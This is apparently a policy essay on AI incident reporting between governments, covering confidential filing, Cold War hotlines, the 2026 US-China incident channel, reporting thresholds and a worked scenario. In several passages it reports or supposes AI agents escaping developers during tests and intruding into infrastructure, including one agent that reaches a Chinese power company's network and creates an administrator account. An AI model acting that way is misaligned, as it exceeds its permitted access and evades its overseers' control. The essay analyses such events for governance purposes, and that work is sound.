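Confidential filing informs a government but not the public. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law, and New York's RAISE Act also provides for confidential filing. Companies can therefore describe a weakness without revealing it to attackers. But neither state has to pass the reports on, so a foreign government at risk may not learn of the danger.

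### Secret reports and public accountability

The public cannot judge how officials handled a report that it never sees. A regulator might ignore a serious warning, or help a favoured company hide one. Governments can be shut out too. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had spent a decade changing how the IAEA checks for violations without explaining the changes to its member states. Secret evidence can also compromise the body that uses it, as the CIA's involvement did in Iraq. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for the agencies and the inspectors, but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

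Defenders of confidentiality reply that without it, companies would often not report incidents at all. For example, companies might report 20 of every 100 incidents if every report became public, but 60 if reports stayed confidential. If the government later published accounts of half of those 60, the public would learn about 30 incidents instead of 20, but if it published only a tenth, the public would learn about just 6. In this example, the public gains only if the government publishes more than a third of the confidential reports, though officials have more to act on either way.

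The experience of the Yugoslavia tribunal and the IAEA supports this reply, but their sources mainly gave evidence about other people's wrongdoing. A company reporting its own incident has more to fear from the regulator, so confidentiality may do less to encourage reports. Confidentiality also serves the public only if someone outside the regulator, such as a legislative committee, can read the full reports. Otherwise, officials could use it to hide their own mistakes. Even without a secrecy rule, Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to stay silent about the Medicare breach.

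A law could also require a company to publish what it withheld after a set period, unless it showed that the danger remained. A reason such as "attackers could use this" usually weakens once engineers have fixed the flaw. The Bank of England disclosed its loans about ten months after the banks had repaid them, when disclosure could no longer start a run.

### A stolen model

A government can usually protect itself with only some of the facts about a danger, though people arguing about secrecy often treat a warning as all or nothing. In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency in country A learns that criminals have copied a developer's model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs factories and power stations. Country B has plants that use such software.

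| Fact | Does country B need it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When the theft happened | Yes | Shows how far back to search its records |
| What the model can do, and against which systems | Yes | Shows which plants to protect first |
| Whether the thieves have removed the safeguards | Yes | Affects how many people could misuse the model |
| How many chips a copy needs | Yes | Helps to identify cloud companies that might be hosting it |
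| Signs of an attack, such as network addresses | Yes | Lets plants detect and block it |
| Who the thieves are | In part | "Criminals" may be enough for defence, while police need names |
| How the thieves got in | Only if its own companies have the same weakness | They need to close it |
| The weights and training methods | No | Would create another copy to steal |
| The exact questions that produced dangerous answers | No | Could help an attacker who has the model |
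| Who told country A | No | Could endanger the source |
| The developer's financial losses and legal advice | No | Have no bearing on defence |

Almost everything country B needs to know would fit on a page. It does not need any of the developer's trade secrets, so protecting them justifies leaving details out of the warning but not staying silent. If country B doubted the claim, the developer could let country B's experts test the original model under supervision.

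The developer or country A might still prefer not to disclose that model weights were stolen. The Washington Institute describes a similar reluctance among states to admit that nuclear material is missing, even after someone else has seized it. Stolen weights are easier to deny because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not show anything missing.

The network addresses are the hardest item to share. Country B needs them to block an attack, but if country A got them by intercepting the thieves' messages, passing them on could reveal the interception. Country A could ask the developer to search its records of the theft for the same addresses. If the developer finds them, it can give them to country B without exposing country A's source.

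## Government-to-government channels for AI incidents

A government that has decided what to put in a warning still needs an office abroad that will receive it. Rival governments have set up lines for warnings since the Cold War, and the record of those lines gives some idea of what to expect from the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026.

### The line between Moscow and Washington

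During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took almost 12 hours to reach Washington. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. The line carried text rather than voice, which gave translators time to work and leaders time to think. Operators at each end sent test messages every hour.

In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent planes to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the planes were for, because Soviet forces in the area might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. People who want a similar hotline for AI mostly have this kind of message in mind.

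Governments can still send false messages over a direct line. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the line to Moscow to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed the head of that government. Carter said publicly that Brezhnev was not telling the truth.

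The 1963 agreement let each side decide what warranted a message. In 1971 the two governments agreed to tell each other immediately about three kinds of event if they could lead to war: an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, the detection of unidentified objects by warning systems, and interference with those systems. The duty therefore begins before anyone knows the cause. That would suit AI incidents, since a government may find an AI agent in its power grid long before it knows whose it is.

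### Something to send every day

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a nuclear risk reduction centre in each capital. Duty officers there exchange notices in a standard format, for example about missile launches. Under New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023, or about six a day. An urgent message therefore goes to people who are already at work and know the format.

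Most of this traffic stopped after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, but it said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches under an older agreement. In November 2024 it sent a notice about 30 minutes before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, so without the notice American officers would have had more reason to fear a nuclear attack.

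In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for serious cyber incidents, and in October 2016 American officials used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Emails stolen by Russian hackers had already been in the news for months, and it is hard to tell whether the warning prevented further interference.

A notice can also reach the right government without reaching the people who need it. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, as the rules required, but nobody had passed the notice to the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. To them the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, and officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within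 minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was heading away from their territory. Analysts disagree about how dangerous the incident was.

### Calls that nobody answered

Washington's lines to Beijing have a worse record. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room.

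China has also cut off contact deliberately. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks, and its senior officers stopped taking the Pentagon's calls. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The American defence secretary asked to speak to his counterpart the same day, and China refused. Later that year it declined a meeting between the two defence ministers, complaining of American sanctions on its own minister.

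Chinese officials have a reason for this besides annoyance. They think the danger comes mainly from American ships and planes operating close to China, and that a hotline making those operations safer would encourage more of them. They may think similarly about AI if they believe American companies are taking the larger risks.

Military contacts resumed after the two presidents met in November 2023, and in September 2024 China told the United States in advance about a long-range missile test over the Pacific. The refusals mostly involved calls between ministers and generals, which are political events. Governments might be less tempted to suspend routine notices between duty officers, although Russia stopped sending notices required by New START when it suspended the treaty.

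### The channel agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi talked about a regular AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times.

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's senior economic official, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how the system would work. On 8 September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, an accusation China called groundless. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident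 alert system to China* that the proposal left chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept.

Beijing accepted within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, and the two governments published separate accounts. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The wording below follows Tulsa Today's reprint, *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

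| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |
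| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No mention of this |

The two governments described the channel in almost the same words apart from the name of the technology, so their officials had probably negotiated the text. Their shared wording doesn't define an incident, and it commits them only to creating a channel. The Chinese ministry added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither government has explained which line an officer should use if a military AI system causes an incident.

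Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises him as saying that either country would be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his warning that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

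Bessent's November wording is narrower than his September proposal in one respect. It covers incidents involving a country's own models, so the country has to know that the model is its own. The September proposal covered threats to national security, which can come from an agent that nobody has identified. It's also unclear which country is responsible when criminals in one run a freely downloadable model from the other.

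### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff (2026). China's Xinhua news agency reported that Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human control. The reported agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it concerns how armed forces use AI and includes no procedure for reporting accidents.

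Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. In Shenzhen, he told reporters that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive (translated from the Czech news site iDNES.cz). When asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what either side should do after an alert. Neither government had announced a deadline in hours or any duty for companies. The meeting is not known to have settled any of these points. In its readout, China promised an "action plan" for relations in general, and the White House had not yet published a readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

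Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and their trade war truce runs out on 10 January 2027. Officials could agree on the details of the channel in Miami, or a dispute over chips or tariffs could delay an agreement.

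### Would anyone use it?

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that the mechanism does not need mutual trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side establish the facts early in a crisis, when the risk of miscalculation is high. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, argues that if agents like those in the OpenAI breakouts got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

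Other supporters value the contact itself. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations more durable than personal diplomacy alone could (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly think the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an AI crisis happens.

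Sceptics doubt that the two governments will have much to discuss. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks a notification system is easily achievable but questions whether the governments will use it well. He also notes that the plan has no role for private companies, although they are usually the first to know about an incident.

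History supports both sides to some extent. The message about the Liberty shows that a line can be useful between governments that deeply distrust each other. But in 1967 Johnson knew where his planes were going because they belonged to his own navy. An American president may not know that an agent has escaped from a company in San Francisco, and so may be unable to warn Beijing even with a direct line.

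The centres opened after 1987 also suggest that a channel needs regular, routine use. If the United States and China used theirs only for grave emergencies, and one occurred every two years, an officer on a two-year posting might never handle a real alert. The two countries could start by exchanging daily test messages and incident reports that companies have already published, which would reveal nothing new. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited technical information that is similarly harmless, but warns that distrust could slow even this.

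### Where to set the trigger

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy proposal, calls for each government to report an incident if an AI system kills or seriously harms more than one person, causes losses of more than $200,000, or seriously breaches or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. The government would send the report through national contact points within 48 hours of the incident. The report would describe the model, the failure, the effects, the follow-up and whether the problem had been contained.

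These criteria can be tried on the three incidents of 2026 whose dates are known best.

| Incident | More than one person harmed? | Losses above $200,000? | Critical infrastructure affected for an hour? | Developer aware within 48 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | Possibly | Probably not | No, it took 9 days |
| Medicare portal | No | None known | Unclear, since the agent got in but is not known to have disrupted anything | No, it took 54 days |
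| False police tip | No | No | No | No, it took 72 days |

None of the three cases clearly qualifies, and in each the deadline would have passed before the developer knew anything had happened. A deadline that ran from discovery would be fairer, but it would still conflict with American rules for companies. New York will give developers 72 hours to report most incidents and California gives them 15 days, so a company could obey the law and still report too late for Washington to tell Beijing within 48 hours.

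The financial threshold, on the other hand, would cover many events that create no risk of a crisis. In early 2024, fraudsters used a deepfake video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into sending them about $25 million. The loss was 125 times the threshold, but nobody would have mistaken the fraud for an act of war.

A better test, suggested by the 1971 agreement, is whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack. An AI agent from one country entering the other's infrastructure would qualify even if it did no damage, and so would an intrusion that neither side could explain. The framework of Gomez and colleagues, which calls for immediate escalation of any loss of control, would also cover such cases. A test based on possible misreading would miss some dangers, such as stolen model weights or a new way to make a biological weapon, so those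 would need separate triggers.

The short proposal calls for voluntary, confidential reporting without penalties, on the expectation that mistrust will rule out anything stricter. That seems realistic. The proposal also suggests that developers from both countries jointly review the reports, which seems less realistic while Washington accuses Chinese developers of copying American models.

### An agent in a Chinese power company

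Suppose an agent being tested by an American developer gets onto the internet and into the network of a regional power company in China. It copies diagrams of the network and creates an administrator account, but doesn't interrupt the power supply. Twenty hours later, the company's staff notice a foreign intruder. Chinese rules require them to report it within an hour, so regulators in Beijing know within 21 hours of the intrusion.

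It looks to those regulators like preparation for sabotage. States carry out such operations, and American agencies have accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American utilities for the same purpose. Suppose also that the developer finds the problem and stops the agent at hour 22, much faster than in any of the three cases above. The messages might then go like this.

| Hour | Sender | Recipient | Content | How the recipient can check it |
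|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Developer | US contact office | Times, network addresses, the new account, and when the agent stopped | Reads the developer's logs |
| 24 | US office | Chinese contact office | A private company's agent got in during a test; the same technical details; when to expect the next message | Asks the power company to look |
| 25 | Chinese office | Power company | The addresses and the account to delete | Compares them with its own logs |
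| 27 | Chinese office | US office | Confirmation of receipt, what the power company found, and questions | Asks the developer to compare records |
| 36 | US office | Chinese office | The task the agent had been given, longer extracts from its logs, and other organisations it entered | Compares the logs with the power company's and asks the other victims |
| 96 | US office | Chinese office | The cause, the repair, and corrections to earlier messages | Asks for an outside evaluator's opinion |

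The message at hour 24 must be short and must not claim too much. The officer who writes it may not know what American intelligence agencies are doing in the same network. Writing "The company has told us that its agent did this" is safer than saying that no American official was involved, because one false statement would make China doubt the rest.

China will wonder whether the message is a cover story for spies it has just caught. Suppose its officials initially think there is an 80% chance that the intrusion was a government operation and a 20% chance that it was an accident. They expect the United States to send such a message after 90% of accidents, but also after 30% of operations that China has discovered. By Bayes' rule, the message raises the chance of an accident to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%, so China would still think an operation more likely.

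If the message reveals an administrator account that the power company has not yet found, an accident becomes more likely, because a spy would want to keep the account secret. If the United States would give away such an account in only 5% of real operations, a message that includes it raises the chance of an accident to about 82%. The time the traffic stopped is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the Americans controlled the intruder. Reports from other victims would help more, especially American ones, because a spy would have little reason to break into their systems.

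A message would be most believable if it arrived before hour 20, while the power company had still noticed nothing, because governments rarely confess to operations that nobody has discovered. If China put the chance of such a confession at 1%, the same calculation would give about a 96% chance of an accident. But a nervous official would also be most tempted to withhold the message at this stage, since China might never find out.

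### When Washington knows nothing

The case above assumes that the developer tells its government within an hour, which the White House has demanded but no statute clearly requires. The developer could also write directly to the power company, but an engineer in China might reasonably suspect that an unexpected email from an American AI company is another attack.

If the developer took nine days to notice, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face, China would have to send the first message. It would need to be a question, with the intruder's network addresses attached. The US office could forward the addresses to each American frontier developer and ask for an answer within hours. Searching for a known address is much quicker than reviewing every old test, and a victim may well have one, as Hugging Face did. This would give companies a clear role in the channel without having them communicate directly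 with Beijing, but they would need staff on call and permission to share what they found.

Asking would also be risky for China, because it would reveal that the power company had detected the intruder. If the intruder was an American spy, asking would alert the spy, so Chinese officials might prefer to watch quietly for a few days. American officials would face the same choice if a Chinese agent turned up in an American utility. The Chinese government can probably force a company to answer more easily than the American government can, but it can also order the company to say nothing.

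If the agent had instead entered a Vietnamese power company's systems, the channel would not have helped, because it connects only two governments. A warning to Vietnam could end up in a public inbox, as OpenAI's warning to Australia did. To avoid this, governments could name round-the-clock contact points for AI incidents, as they already do for outbreaks and nuclear accidents. They could do this without first agreeing on what counts as an AI incident.
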